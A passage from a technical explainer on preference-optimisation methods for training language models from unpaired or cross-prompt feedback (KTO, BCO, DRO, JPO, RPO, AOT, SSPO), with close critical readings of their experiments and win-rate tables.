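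DRO won 63.4% of direct comparisons with KTO on a T5 model with 770 million parameters and 57.5% on one with 3 billion, using UltraFeedback data and Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learned value, because DRO trained on the numerical scores, while KTO received only a label for whether each score was above the batch average. KTO also did best at 5.0, the highest of the three values of β tested, so a higher value might have worked better.

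A separate test on the smaller model shows the effect of V more clearly. Against the SFT model, DRO won 76.6% of comparisons when V could vary and 72.1% when V was one number for the whole batch. KTO won 67.5%, with four times as many training steps. Much of DRO's lead over KTO must therefore come from something other than the varying V, perhaps the scores. A varying V also takes more resources, because it worked well only as a separate network. When the policy and V shared a network, the win rate fell to 55.5%.

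Richemond and colleagues also derive a version without the second network. For a fixed policy, the best V(x) is the average of r(x, y) − β · log-ratio over the answers to that prompt, and inserting this average turns the loss into a variance. The variance can't be estimated from a single answer, so they compute it over a batch of different prompts. The resulting model beats the SFT model but not the one trained with a learned V. With two answers to each prompt, the variance depends only on the differences between their rewards and log-ratios, not on V. Replacing the difference in rewards with a preference label gives IPO's loss.

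## Comparing answers to different prompts

A pairwise loss can also subtract the score of a bad answer to one prompt from the score of a good answer to another. This needs no baseline like KTO's or BCO's, but log Z no longer cancels. Joint Preference Optimization (JPO) deals with this by including the probability of the prompt in the loss. RPO gives more weight to contrasts between similar prompts, and AOT matches good and bad answers by rank. Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization (SSPO) compares single answers with a threshold learned from a few pairs.

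The leftover difference, log Z(x₁) − log Z(x₂), does limited damage because the comparison between two answers sets only the size of DPO's gradient step, not its direction, even when the answers belong to different prompts. In the earlier toy case with two prompts, contrasting the better answer to the first (reward 1) with the worse answer to the second (reward 2) gives a weight of 0.27 from the log-ratios alone and 0.73 with log Z included. At the start of training, every log-ratio is zero and every contrast has a weight of 0.5, so it makes no difference which good answer is paired with which bad one. Errors build up later, because the weights determine which answers' probabilities training keeps changing.

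### Judging answers across prompts

In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) show annotators two prompts with one answer each and ask which answer is the better response to its own prompt, considering accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. In one example, a user's dog keeps scratching but has no fleas, and the answer suggests dry skin as the cause and recommends a bath. Another user wants a chili recipe, and the answer is a refusal that contradicts itself. Each answer had lost to another answer to its own prompt, but the annotator preferred the one about the dog to the one about chili.

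Ordinary preference pairs don't show which of two losing answers is better. When both answers had won their own comparison, or both had lost, annotators preferred one of them in 71% of cases. When one had won and the other had lost, annotators preferred the losing answer in 19% of cases and called a tie in 28%. An answer can beat a poor alternative and still be worse than the losing answer to another prompt.

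Answers to different prompts are somewhat harder to compare than answers to the same prompt. Human annotators agreed with each other on 62% of cross-prompt comparisons of summaries and 69% of same-prompt ones. For dialogue, the figures were 68.8% and 70.1%. Bansal and colleagues also expect difficulty when the prompts call for different qualities in an answer, as when one user asks how to cook fried rice and another asks how to steal a neighbour's wifi.

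### The probability of the prompt

JPO's loss has the same shape as DPO's, but it uses the probability p(x, y) that the model writes the prompt and then the answer:

−log σ(β log[p_θ(x₁, y₁)/p_ref(x₁, y₁)] − β log[p_θ(x₂, y₂)/p_ref(x₂, y₂)]).

Because p(x, y) is the probability of the prompt times that of the answer given the prompt, the quantity inside σ equals

β · [log-ratio of y₁ − log-ratio of y₂] + β · [log-ratio of x₁ − log-ratio of x₂].

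If the two prompts are the same, the second bracket is zero and the loss is DPO's.

Bansal and colleagues describe the prompt terms as a correction factor and do not connect them with Z(x), but applying the RLHF objective to a model that writes both prompts and answers shows the connection. The optimal solution is p_ref(x, y) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z, where Z is a single sum over all prompts and answers. Adding up the answers to one prompt gives that prompt a probability of p_ref(x) · Z(x)/Z, so its log-ratio is log Z(x) − log Z. In every comparison log Z cancels, and the prompt terms supply exactly the difference in log Z(x) that is missing from the answers' log-ratios.

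In the toy case, suppose the reference model gives each prompt a probability of 0.5. The best joint model gives the prompts probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88, so their log-ratios are −1.43 and 0.57. Adding these to the answers' log-ratios of 0.38 and −0.62 gives −1.05 and −0.05. The first answer then has a 27% chance of winning, as the Bradley–Terry model requires.

JPO thus uses the prompt's probability to represent what DRO learns with a second network. As a result, the model becomes more likely to write prompts that have good answers, a side effect that a chat assistant doesn't need. The prompt terms match log Z(x) only at the optimum. When a prompt appears with just one answer, training can reduce the loss equally well by changing the prompt's probability or the answer's, and the data doesn't determine how much each changes.

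### Does JPO gain from the contrast or from extra labels?

Bansal and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on Reddit TL;DR and on the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH. ChatGPT provided the training labels and judged the models' answers against those in the datasets. The table shows win rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs and three sampling temperatures.

| | TL;DR | Anthropic-HH, helpfulness |
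|---|---|---|
| SFT | 43.8 | 57.4 |
| DPO | 67.7 | 71.7 |
| KTO | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| JPO | 72.9 | 75.0 |

JPO trained on the same-prompt comparisons plus about as many cross-prompt ones, so it had about twice as many labels as DPO, though it saw no new answers. Most of its lead over DPO on summaries doesn't come from these extra labels. In a further test on TL;DR, JPO used half of each kind of comparison, for the same total as DPO, and still won 71.9%. With cross-prompt comparisons alone, it won 71.7%. Going from 4,000 to 9,000 cross-prompt comparisons changed the win rate by less than one point.

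JPO's advantage may not come from the cross-prompt judgements either. KTO reached 71.4% on TL;DR without them, half a point below JPO at equal size. On dialogue, JPO led KTO by 3.5 points, but the two were not compared at equal size. TL;DR is also an easy test of the missing log Z, because all its prompts set the same task.

For AlpacaEval 2, Bansal and colleagues matched chosen answers from UltraFeedback with rejected answers to other prompts and assumed, without collecting judgements across prompts, that the chosen ones were better. JPO beat DPO by 1.8 points in length-controlled win rate, after a search over three learning rates for JPO. The assumption must often be wrong, because annotators failed to prefer the previously chosen answer in almost half of such comparisons.

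### RPO: more weight for similar prompts

Yin, Wang and colleagues, in *Relative Preference Optimization*, rely on the same assumption but apply it mainly to similar prompts. RPO contrasts every good answer in a batch with every bad one, so eight pairs yield 64 contrasts instead of DPO's eight. Like BCO, RPO represents prompts with a small text-embedding model, and the cosine distance d between two prompts is 0 when they are identical and around 1 when they are unrelated. Each contrast gets a weight ω proportional to exp(−d/τ), scaled so that the weights for each good answer add up to 1. Its loss is

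−log σ(ω · β · [log-ratio of good answer − log-ratio of bad answer]).

The temperature τ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. Suppose a good answer is compared with three bad ones, whose prompts are at distances of 0, 0.3 and 1 from its own. At τ = 0.5, the weights are 0.59, 0.33 and 0.08.

Yin and colleagues argue that similar prompts have similar values of Z(x), and that a low weight limits the harm where the values differ. A low weight does limit the harm, but it shrinks the useful signal by the same factor as the error. The claim about similar prompts is less secure, because Z(x) depends on how rewarding the reference model's answers are, and similarly worded prompts can differ in difficulty. For example, a request to prove that there are infinitely many primes closely resembles one about twin primes, but the first has a short classical proof and the second is an open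 problem. Yin and colleagues suggest that future work could use a neural network to estimate Z(x) for each prompt.

They tested the weights on Mistral-7B with Anthropic-HH. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the dataset's preferred ones.

| | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 72.3% |
| RPO, all contrasts weighted equally | 68.4% |
| RPO, same-prompt contrast weighted 0.8 | 69.9% |
| RPO, weighted by similarity, pairs broken up | 75.0% |
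| RPO, weighted by similarity, pairs intact | 78.5% |

Every version used the same answers, so more data cannot explain the differences. Adding cross-prompt contrasts alone seems to lower the win rate, while adding them with similarity weighting seems to raise it above DPO's. But each win rate is based on 256 comparisons and has a standard error of nearly 3 points. Even the 6-point gap between DPO and the best version is less than two standard errors of the difference.

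The broader comparison gives firmer support to RPO with intact pairs. The first four columns again show win rates against the datasets' preferred answers.

| | HH, Llama-2-7B | HH, Llama-2-13B | HH, Mistral-7B | Summaries, Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 53.9 | 46.5 | 63.5 | 34.0 | 21.6 |
| DPO | 63.7 | 63.3 | 72.3 | 48.8 | 30.8 |
| KTO | 67.8 | 71.5 | 61.1 | 39.5 | 15.1 |
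| RPO, pairs broken up | 61.3 | 70.3 | 75.0 | 50.4 | 31.2 |
| RPO, pairs intact | 68.8 | 72.7 | 78.5 | 50.0 | 38.9 |

With intact pairs, RPO beats DPO in every column, and its 8-point lead on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2 is much larger than noise would explain. With broken pairs, it scores within 3 points of DPO in four of the five columns. Cross-prompt contrasts thus work best when added to same-prompt ones. When they replace same-prompt contrasts, RPO is roughly as good as DPO, which is still useful for data without pairs.

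Another explanation for the gain is that ω multiplies β, so RPO in effect trains with a smaller β than DPO. In the same setup on Mistral-7B, DPO's win rate rose from 58.6% to 72.3% as β fell from 0.8 to 0.1, the smallest value tested, and an even smaller β might have raised it further. But a smaller β cannot explain all of the gain, because equal weighting also shrinks β and did worse than DPO. The comparison with KTO is also not entirely fair, because Yin and colleagues list a single learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which suits DPO but is well below the usual rate for KTO.

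RPO needs enough pairs in each batch to contrast answers to similar prompts. With two pairs per GPU, its win rate was 71.5%, slightly lower than DPO's, and with eight it was 78.5%.

### AOT: comparing by rank

Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) introduce AOT in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*. AOT aims for good answers, as a group, to have higher rewards than bad answers at every rank. The best good answer should score higher than the best bad answer, the median good answer higher than the median bad one, and so on down to the worst. This condition, called first-order stochastic dominance, does not assume that any particular good answer beats any particular bad one.

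AOT sorts the good answers and the bad answers separately by reward, then matches them by rank. If three good answers have rewards of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2, and three bad ones have 0.3, 0.2 and −0.4, AOT matches 0.5 with 0.3, 0.1 with 0.2, and −0.2 with −0.4.

| Rank | Good | Bad | Gap | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 | 0.598 | 0.450 |
| Middle | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.744 | 0.525 |
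| Lowest | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.2 | 0.598 | 0.450 |

Only the middle rank fails, so its two answers get the most weight. The loss for each match is −log σ(gap), as in DPO, and the average loss is 0.647. After each training step, AOT computes and sorts the rewards of a new batch.

The name AOT refers to optimal transport, the problem of matching two sets of values so that the total loss over the matched pairs is as small as possible. For single numbers and a convex loss such as −log σ, matching by rank always gives the smallest total. If the data instead paired 0.5 with −0.4, 0.1 with 0.2 and −0.2 with 0.3, DPO's average loss would be 0.687. On paired data, AOT's unpaired loss is therefore a lower bound on DPO's loss, whereas BCO's is an upper bound, so reducing AOT's loss doesn't guarantee a low DPO loss. Suppose three prompts have good answers with rewards of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and bad answers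 with rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0. After sorting, the good reward is 0.1 higher than the bad one at every rank, although the first two prompts have their answers in the wrong order.

Sorting removes some of the differences between prompts. Given the running example and the second prompt, where both log-ratios are 6 lower, AOT matches the good answer at +5 with the bad answer at +2, and the good answer at −1 with the bad answer at −4. These are the original pairs, so the loss is the same as DPO's. This works because each prompt contributes one good and one bad answer. If a product log held only the good answer to the second prompt and the bad answer to the first, AOT would match −1 with +2, as if the policy favoured the bad answer. AOT does not reweight prompts to correct for this, as BCO does.

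The paired variant of AOT sorts margins instead. For each pair, the margin is the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, computed first under the policy and then under the reference model. In the running example, the margins are −38 and −41. The method sorts the two lists of margins separately and trains the policy so that its margins exceed the reference model's at every rank. An amount common to both answers to a prompt cancels in each margin, as in DPO, and only the comparison with the reference model can involve different prompts. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) presents the two variants as the same dominance problem applied to different quantities.

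Melnyk and colleagues trained five models with each method on the same UltraFeedback pairs. The unpaired variant of AOT did not use the information about which answers were paired. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates in per cent, as judged by Llama-3-70B.

| | Merlinite-7B | OpenHermes-7B | Starling-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28.8 | 5.6 | 14.3 | 25.4 | 25.6 |
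| DPO | 36.8 | 17.9 | 28.6 | 33.1 | 28.8 |
| IPO | 43.1 | 15.5 | 28.6 | 33.2 | 28.4 |
| KTO | 35.7 | 12.6 | 27.2 | 28.5 | 27.4 |
| AOT, paired | 44.3 | 24.4 | 30.4 | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| AOT, unpaired | 48.4 | 22.5 | 34.4 | 35.8 | 34.3 |

One of the two AOT variants came first on every model. With GPT-4 as the judge, Merlinite scored 31.3% after unpaired AOT, 29.9% after paired AOT and 27.4% after DPO. Four repeated runs on Merlinite, again with the Llama judge, averaged 48.1% for unpaired AOT, 46.8% for paired AOT, 45.7% for IPO and 39.2% for DPO. The standard deviations for paired AOT and IPO were about 1.5 points, so the difference between those two could easily be noise, but all three methods scored well above DPO. On the other benchmarks, including GSM8K, the methods mostly scored within a point or two of each other.

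The gain cannot come from more data, and it is odd that ignoring the pairing improves a method. Matching by rank may help because it evens out the weights. In the small case, DPO with the alternative pairing would give the three pairs weights of 0.289, 0.525 and 0.622, while AOT's range only from 0.450 to 0.525. AOT therefore puts less emphasis on pairs that strongly contradict the policy, some of which may be mislabelled. The experiments do not isolate this effect, but they show that win rates rise with the number of answers sorted together, up to the memory limit of 35 per GPU, as would be expected if sorting itself matters.

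These tests also favoured the unpaired variant, because the good and bad answers came from the same prompts. Melnyk and colleagues ran a more realistic test on two datasets with one scored answer per prompt, HelpSteer and PKU BeaverTails, and counted answers above the median score as good. They compared AOT only with KTO and reported no AlpacaEval results, so the evidence for AOT's clear advantage on AlpacaEval comes from data that was originally paired. On BeaverTails, a safety dataset, AOT scored 56.3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and KTO scored 43.5. All other differences, on both datasets, were below one point.

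### SSPO: a threshold learned from a few pairs

In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) start with even less information. They combine a few hundred or a few thousand pairs with a large pool of unlabelled single answers, such as data for supervised fine-tuning. They set a threshold δ using the pairs, then use it to label the pool.

SSPO uses SimPO's reward. It estimates how the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers in the pairs are distributed, then picks the threshold δ that would misclassify the fewest of them. An unlabelled answer counts as good if its reward is above δ and bad if it is below. The loss treats the answer as having won or lost against an imaginary answer whose reward is δ. All prompts share this baseline, as in BCO, so the loss doesn't compare the unlabelled answer with any real answer to another prompt.

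This reward is lower for prompts whose answers are hard to predict, so using the same threshold for all prompts is risky. At β = 2, the two answers in the running example have rewards of −2.4 and −2.2, and the two poems from the SimPO example have rewards of −4.4 and −4.2. With a threshold of −3.3, SSPO would label both poems bad and both other answers good. Training on these labels would then make the poems even less probable.

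Lee and colleagues prove that if the average rewards of the good and bad answers in the pairs are far enough apart, then with high probability some reward threshold separates all the good answers from all the bad ones. Early in training the two groups' rewards overlap heavily, so this condition fails. SSPO therefore starts with only the pairs and gradually shifts weight to the unlabelled answers. With 611 pairs and 20,786 unlabelled answers, the weight of the pairs can fall to 2.9%.

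The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from the main experiment, which took its pairs from 1% of UltraFeedback and its unlabelled answers from UltraChat. Spread Preference Annotation (SPA) is an earlier method for scarce data, where a model repeatedly labels its own answers.

| | Mistral-7B, 611 pairs | Mistral-7B, 6,113 pairs | Llama-3-8B, 611 pairs | Llama-3-8B, 6,113 pairs |
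|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0 | 18.0 | 12.1 | 13.0 |
| SimPO | 13.2 | 18.1 | 14.3 | 13.0 |
| KTO | 16.4 | 18.8 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| SPA | 18.2 | 19.1 | 13.4 | 14.5 |
| SSPO | 26.7 | 30.0 | 14.8 | 20.7 |

On Mistral, SSPO trained on 611 pairs beats every other method trained on ten times as many. On Llama-3 with 611 pairs, SSPO does not lead, and another semi-supervised method scores 14.9%.

DPO, SimPO and KTO trained only on the pairs, while SSPO also trained on more than 20,000 extra answers, so at least part of its gain comes from more data. Lee and colleagues' case study also suggests that the extra answers helped. Asked how to sew on a button, the SSPO model gives a numbered guide that resembles an UltraChat answer on the same subject, while the KTO model gives two vague sentences. Plain fine-tuning on the UltraChat answers might have taught the same format. The starting models had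 already gone through such fine-tuning, but showing what the threshold adds would require a baseline that continued it alongside DPO or SimPO.

A small synthetic test raises the same doubt. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 to prefer the shortest of ten words to the longest, using 10 to 100 pairs and 1,000 unpaired examples. With 10 correctly labelled pairs, SSPO reached 84% accuracy and SimPO 76%. When they swapped the labels of half the pairs, the labels no longer favoured short words over long ones. SSPO still reached 76%, so something other than the preference labels must have produced that result.

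## Experiments that break up or unbalance the pairs

Data can be unpaired in three ways. An answer may have no counterpart with the opposite label for the same prompt, good and bad answers may differ in number, and the good answers may respond to different kinds of prompts than the bad ones. A product's feedback log usually has all three features, but most experiments start from paired data and create one or two of them artificially. Which ones they create matters because a method that works well with missing counterparts may still fail when the prompts differ.

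| Experiment | Answers without a counterpart | Good to bad | Prompts behind the two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO on split pairs | None | 1 to 1 | The same |
| KTO on one answer per prompt | All | About 1 to 1 | The same kinds |
| KTO without 90% of the good answers | 90% of the bad ones | 1 to 10 | The same kinds |
| KTO and BCO on HelpSteer2 ratings | 23% | 39 to 61 | Nearly the same |
| KTO and BCO on simulated user feedback | All | Varies | Different mixes |

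### Splitting the pairs and keeping one answer per prompt

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Zephyr-β-SFT, the fine-tuned Mistral-7B from the KTO ablations, for one pass through UltraFeedback. They used the pairs for DPO and the same answers, individually labeled, for KTO. In another KTO run, they kept only one answer to each prompt, either the chosen or the rejected one. The table below adds MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects), HumanEval (short programming problems) and the multilingual TydiQA to the three tests in the ablation table. The last column averages all six scores.

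| | GSM8K | BBH | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | HumanEval | TydiQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 | 57.2 | 30.1 | 36.3 | 35.9 |
| DPO, pairs | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 | 58.2 | 30.1 | 36.5 | 36.1 |
| KTO, both answers | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 | 58.6 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 39.9 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 11.6 | 58.0 | 30.7 | 37.7 | 39.7 |

When KTO trains on only one answer from each pair, it scores 3.5 points lower on GSM8K, 2.7 lower on BBH and 6.5 higher on TydiQA than when it trains on both, and its average is almost the same. Some of these differences may be noise. Every GSM8K score is a multiple of 0.5, as it would be on a sample of 200 questions, and a score near 50% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points. KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO on GSM8K is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between the two KTO runs could easily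 be.

Keeping one answer per prompt also halves the data and, with a single pass over it, the number of training steps. The small drops in performance could therefore come from less training rather than from removing the other answer in each pair. Training KTO on half of the pairs, with both answers kept, would have used the same number of answers and could have separated the two explanations, but the paper does not include this run.

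Splitting the pairs doesn't explain KTO's lead over DPO either. The −log σ variant from the ablations used the same split data but averaged only 36.4, close to DPO's 36.1.

The DPO baseline is also weak, averaging only 0.2 points above the SFT model. Unless they state otherwise, Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's default learning rate and the RMSProp optimiser for every method, to match the original DPO experiments. That rate may not be the best one for DPO on a new model, although it seems to put KTO at a disadvantage too, because KTO usually needs a higher rate. In the SimPO experiments, where Meng and colleagues tuned the learning rate, DPO on UltraFeedback raised the AlpacaEval 2 score of a similarly prepared Mistral-7B from 8.4% to 15.1%. Here it raised the score from 6.4% to 7.8%. Only the first pair of figures is corrected for length, so the two pairs aren't strictly comparable,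 but DPO could probably have done better than it did in the table.

A broader comparison covered four Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and three Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. The models were trained on a combination of Anthropic-HH, OpenAssistant and SHP, which is a collection of Reddit replies. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the SFT targets. After SFT, KTO on split pairs was competitive with DPO on whole pairs at every model size. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. There was no significant difference on the Pythia models.

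The result without SFT is better evidence of DPO's need for SFT than of any effect of pairing. DPO models trained without SFT rambled and invented whole conversations, and their answers became much longer. KTO kept the average length roughly constant, and at 13 and 30 billion parameters it did about as well without SFT as with it.

### Labels that still contain the comparison

Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a second test with one answer per prompt, training Mistral-7B on the OpenAssistant dataset. People had written the answers to each prompt in that dataset independently. The one-answer restriction removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 again judged the model's answers against the SFT targets, and the ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

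| | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before preference training | 52.5% ± 3.7 |
| DPO, pairs | 60.0% ± 3.7 |
| KTO, all answers | 65.2% ± 3.6 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 63.1% ± 3.6 |
| Mistral's own instruction-tuned model | 62.1% ± 3.1 |

KTO with one answer per prompt scored 3.1 points above DPO, about one standard error of the difference. This supports the claim that KTO can match DPO with far less data, but not that it does better. In a human evaluation, the KTO model trained on all the answers did significantly better than DPO. In 214 comparisons for each model, judges preferred KTO's answer to the SFT target 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1% of the time. The judges skipped questions that needed specialist knowledge, such as coding, and did not rate the one-answer version.

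Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this setup captures data from an inherently unpaired distribution. This is reasonable for the answers, because nobody wrote them in response to each other, but the labels still come from paired comparisons. An answer counts as good because somebody ranked it above another answer to the same prompt, even if that other answer has since been removed.

The toy case with two prompts shows the difference this makes. The answers to the first prompt have rewards of 1 and 0, and the answers to the second have rewards of 3 and 2. Labels from comparisons mark the better answer to each prompt as good and the worse one as bad. If the experiment keeps only the better answer to the first prompt and the worse answer to the second, the answer with reward 1 has a good label and the one with reward 2 has a bad label. Each label still correctly shows how the answer compares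 with the other answer to its prompt, even though that other answer is no longer in the data. With the thumbs-up cut-off of 1.5 described earlier, both answers to the first prompt are labelled bad and both answers to the second are labelled good, so the labels only distinguish between the prompts.

When preference pairs are converted into separate labels, half of the labels for every prompt are good before any are discarded, so an easy prompt has no more good labels than a hard one. The annotators' comparisons have thus already removed the differences between prompts that a pairwise loss would otherwise cancel. KTO's results on such data show that its loss works without processing two answers together, but not whether its shared reference point works when some prompts have a larger share of good labels than others.

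### Discarding most of the good answers

To test KTO on unequal numbers of good and bad answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly discarded increasing shares of the good answers before training Llama-7B. They kept all the bad answers and raised λ_D, the weight of each good answer, to compensate. When they discarded 90% of the good answers, they set λ_D to 13.33 and left λ_U, the weight of each bad answer, at 1. For every 1,000 original pairs, this left 100 good answers with a total weight of 1,333 and 1,000 bad answers with a total weight of 1,000, a ratio of 4 to 3. KTO still did better than DPO trained on all the pairs.

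Good answers were discarded at random, so the remaining ones belonged to the same kinds of prompts as the bad answers. Only bad answers lost their counterparts. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether weights can correct for unequal numbers, and a partial test of missing counterparts. It does not test the third feature, different prompts.

DPO is an easy baseline to match or beat at this size, whether or not the model in this test went through SFT first. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, preference training barely improved on SFT for models of up to 7 billion parameters, and DPO without SFT did significantly worse than KTO on Llama-7B.

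SFT would also reduce the information lost by discarding good answers. The SFT targets in these experiments are a subset of the chosen answers, so a model that has been through SFT may have already trained on many of the good answers that the KTO stage leaves out. A product team with few good answers would also have few to use for SFT.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained KTO on good answers only. With β = 0.01, the average over the same six tests was 29.6, compared with 29.7 for SFT on the same data. With β = 0.1 it was 31.1, mostly because GSM8K accuracy was 12.5% instead of 1.0%. The loss explains why KTO and SFT score similarly at low β. Without bad answers, every step raises the probability of a recorded answer, as in SFT, and a small β keeps the weights of all answers close to the maximum of 0.25. KTO then differs from SFT mainly in the size of its steps. KTO behaves as a preference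 method only when the data include some bad answers, and the experiment with 90% fewer good answers kept all the bad ones.

### BCO and KTO on whole pairs

KTO looks weaker in the BCO experiments. In the 2024 version of the paper, KTO gained about half as much as DPO on Anthropic-HH, at a learning rate that was low for KTO. The version Jung and colleagues published at ACL 2025 replaces most of the earlier tests with new ones on Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. In this version, BCO includes the classifier and the shift δ but not the reweighting of prompts.

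The first set of new tests used two paired datasets, UltraFeedback and the smaller Capybara, which contains multi-turn conversations. GPT-4o compared the models' answers with the chosen answers in the test data, and each method had three training runs. KTO did better than SFT but worse than DPO in most combinations of model and dataset. BCO mostly matched DPO, and scored higher, though not significantly, on the two larger models trained on UltraFeedback. Plain cross-entropy, without δ, did better than SFT in every case but worse than DPO.

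Two features of the setup complicate the comparison. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷ for all methods, a tenth of what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO at this model size. The win rates also aren't corrected for length, and Jung and colleagues report that a method's average answer length was roughly proportional to its performance. On Capybara, the Llama-3.2-3B models wrote an average of 417 tokens with BCO, 387 with DPO, 324 with plain cross-entropy and 323 with KTO. GPT-4o was instructed to ignore length, but it may still have favored longer answers.

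Jung and colleagues attribute KTO's weaker results to its reference point, z0. After SFT on the chosen answers, the recorded answers resemble what the reference model would write. The average log-ratio over the reference model's own answers is −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. The average log-ratio of the recorded answers should therefore fall below zero as training changes the policy. KTO replaces negative estimates of z0 with zero, so z0 can't fall below zero with that average. In a run with Llama-3.1-8B on Capybara, z0 fell to zero early and stayed there. The KTO and plain cross-entropy models also remained closer to the reference model than the DPO and BCO models did.

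A numerical example suggests that this explanation fits plain cross-entropy better than KTO. In the example, a good and a bad answer have log-ratios of −1 and −4, and β is 0.1. With a baseline of zero, cross-entropy gives the good answer a weight of 0.525 and the bad one 0.401. It therefore raises the good answer more than it lowers the bad one, which pulls the average back towards zero. BCO's δ would be −0.25, halfway between the two rewards, and both weights would be 0.463. With a reference point of zero, KTO's weights are 0.249 and 0.240, which are nearly equal. Its curve is symmetric around the reference point, and a small error in that point hardly matters. The low learning rate is at least as likely to be why the KTO models moved so little.

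BCO, unlike KTO, keeps a high weight on good answers with very low log-ratios. For this reason, Jung and colleagues recommend it for anyone who wants to treat all data equally, and Ma and colleagues describe its gradients as more informative. The high weight is an advantage if the labels are right, but these experiments did not measure how many were wrong.

### Ratings turned into thumbs

HelpSteer2 is closer to product feedback because most of its prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users shared. Each prompt has two answers with separate helpfulness scores. For DPO, Jung and colleagues used the higher-scoring answer as the chosen one and dropped ties, which left 7,221 pairs. For KTO and BCO, they used the same 14,442 answers but counted a score of 4, the highest, as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. Only 38.65% of the answers got a thumbs-up.

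Unlike the labels in the KTO paper, these don't depend on a comparison between the two answers, so two mediocre answers to the same prompt both get a thumbs-down. Because Jung and colleagues dropped ties, no pair can contain two answers with a score of 4, so every thumbs-up belongs to a different pair. About 5,580 pairs (77%) therefore have one good and one bad answer, and the other 23% have two bad ones. From the pairs with two bad answers, DPO learns which answer is better, while KTO and BCO train the model to make both less likely.

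Despite losing this information, BCO beat DPO on all four models, again with GPT-4o as the judge. KTO beat DPO only on the two smaller ones. Jung and colleagues conclude that turning ratings directly into single labels can work better than turning them into pairs. One possible reason is that a thumbs-down for both answers trains the policy to imitate neither, while DPO can lower its loss by making the better of two poor answers more likely. The training schedule may also have contributed, because all the methods made seven passes through the data, and DPO's loss keeps rewarding a wider gap on pairs the policy has already learned.

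KTO may have had the wrong weights in this test. Good answers were scarce, which calls for a higher λ_D, but the paper gives λ_U as 1.58 and defines it as the weight of bad answers. With λ_D at 1, the bad answers would have about 2.5 times the total weight of the good ones, far outside the range that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend. λ_U may be a misprint for λ_D, since a λ_D of 1.58 would make the two totals almost exactly equal. Either way, the comparison puts KTO at a disadvantage, because its learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁷, a twenty-fifth of the recommended rate.

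Jung and colleagues also used HelpSteer2 to train two released chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this time with three passes over the data and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The table gives percentage win rates, corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2 but not on Arena-Hard.

| | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
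| Before preference training | 20.9 | 26.9 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| DPO | 26.0 | 29.5 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| IPO | 30.3 | 20.4 | 33.0 | 50.2 |
| KTO | 23.4 | 27.8 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| NCA | 25.6 | 29.6 | 30.2 | 49.0 |
| BCO | 28.6 | 31.4 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

Llama's AlpacaEval score again rises about half as much with KTO as with DPO (2.5 points compared with 5.1), and it rises 7.7 points with BCO. BCO's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard is uncertain because the scores have confidence intervals of about ±2 points. With Qwen, every method except IPO scores below the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, and KTO loses 3.2 points. Training on a single dataset of this size could do little to improve Qwen, so its results are a poor test of the methods.

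### Different prompts behind good and bad answers

The third feature, that good and bad answers have different prompts, matters more when a prompt's topic is a better predictor of its answer's label. Suppose half of the answers in a dataset belong to prompts with both a good and a bad answer, and the rest are good answers to chat requests and bad answers to exam questions. A classifier that uses only the topic would label half of the first group and all of the second group correctly, or 75% in total. It would get 50% right if every prompt had both kinds of answer, and 100% if none did. BCO trains the policy as a classifier of good and bad answers. In this example, the policy can lower its loss considerably by making answers to exam questions less probable, whether or not they are correct.

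In the simulated user feedback from the 2024 version of the BCO paper, good and bad answers came from different mixes of tasks. Reweighting the prompts helped StableLM more than the shift δ did, so in that case the mismatch between prompts did more harm than the lack of a good baseline.

This does not completely isolate the effect of the prompts. The answers in each simulated dataset also have no counterparts, are split unequally between good and bad, and are labelled using an absolute cut-off. An experiment could separate the effect of the prompts from these features by removing answers from HelpSteer2 at random in one version and by topic in another, leaving the same number of good and bad answers in both. Any difference between the models trained on the two versions would then come from the prompts.

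### Feedback that never came in pairs

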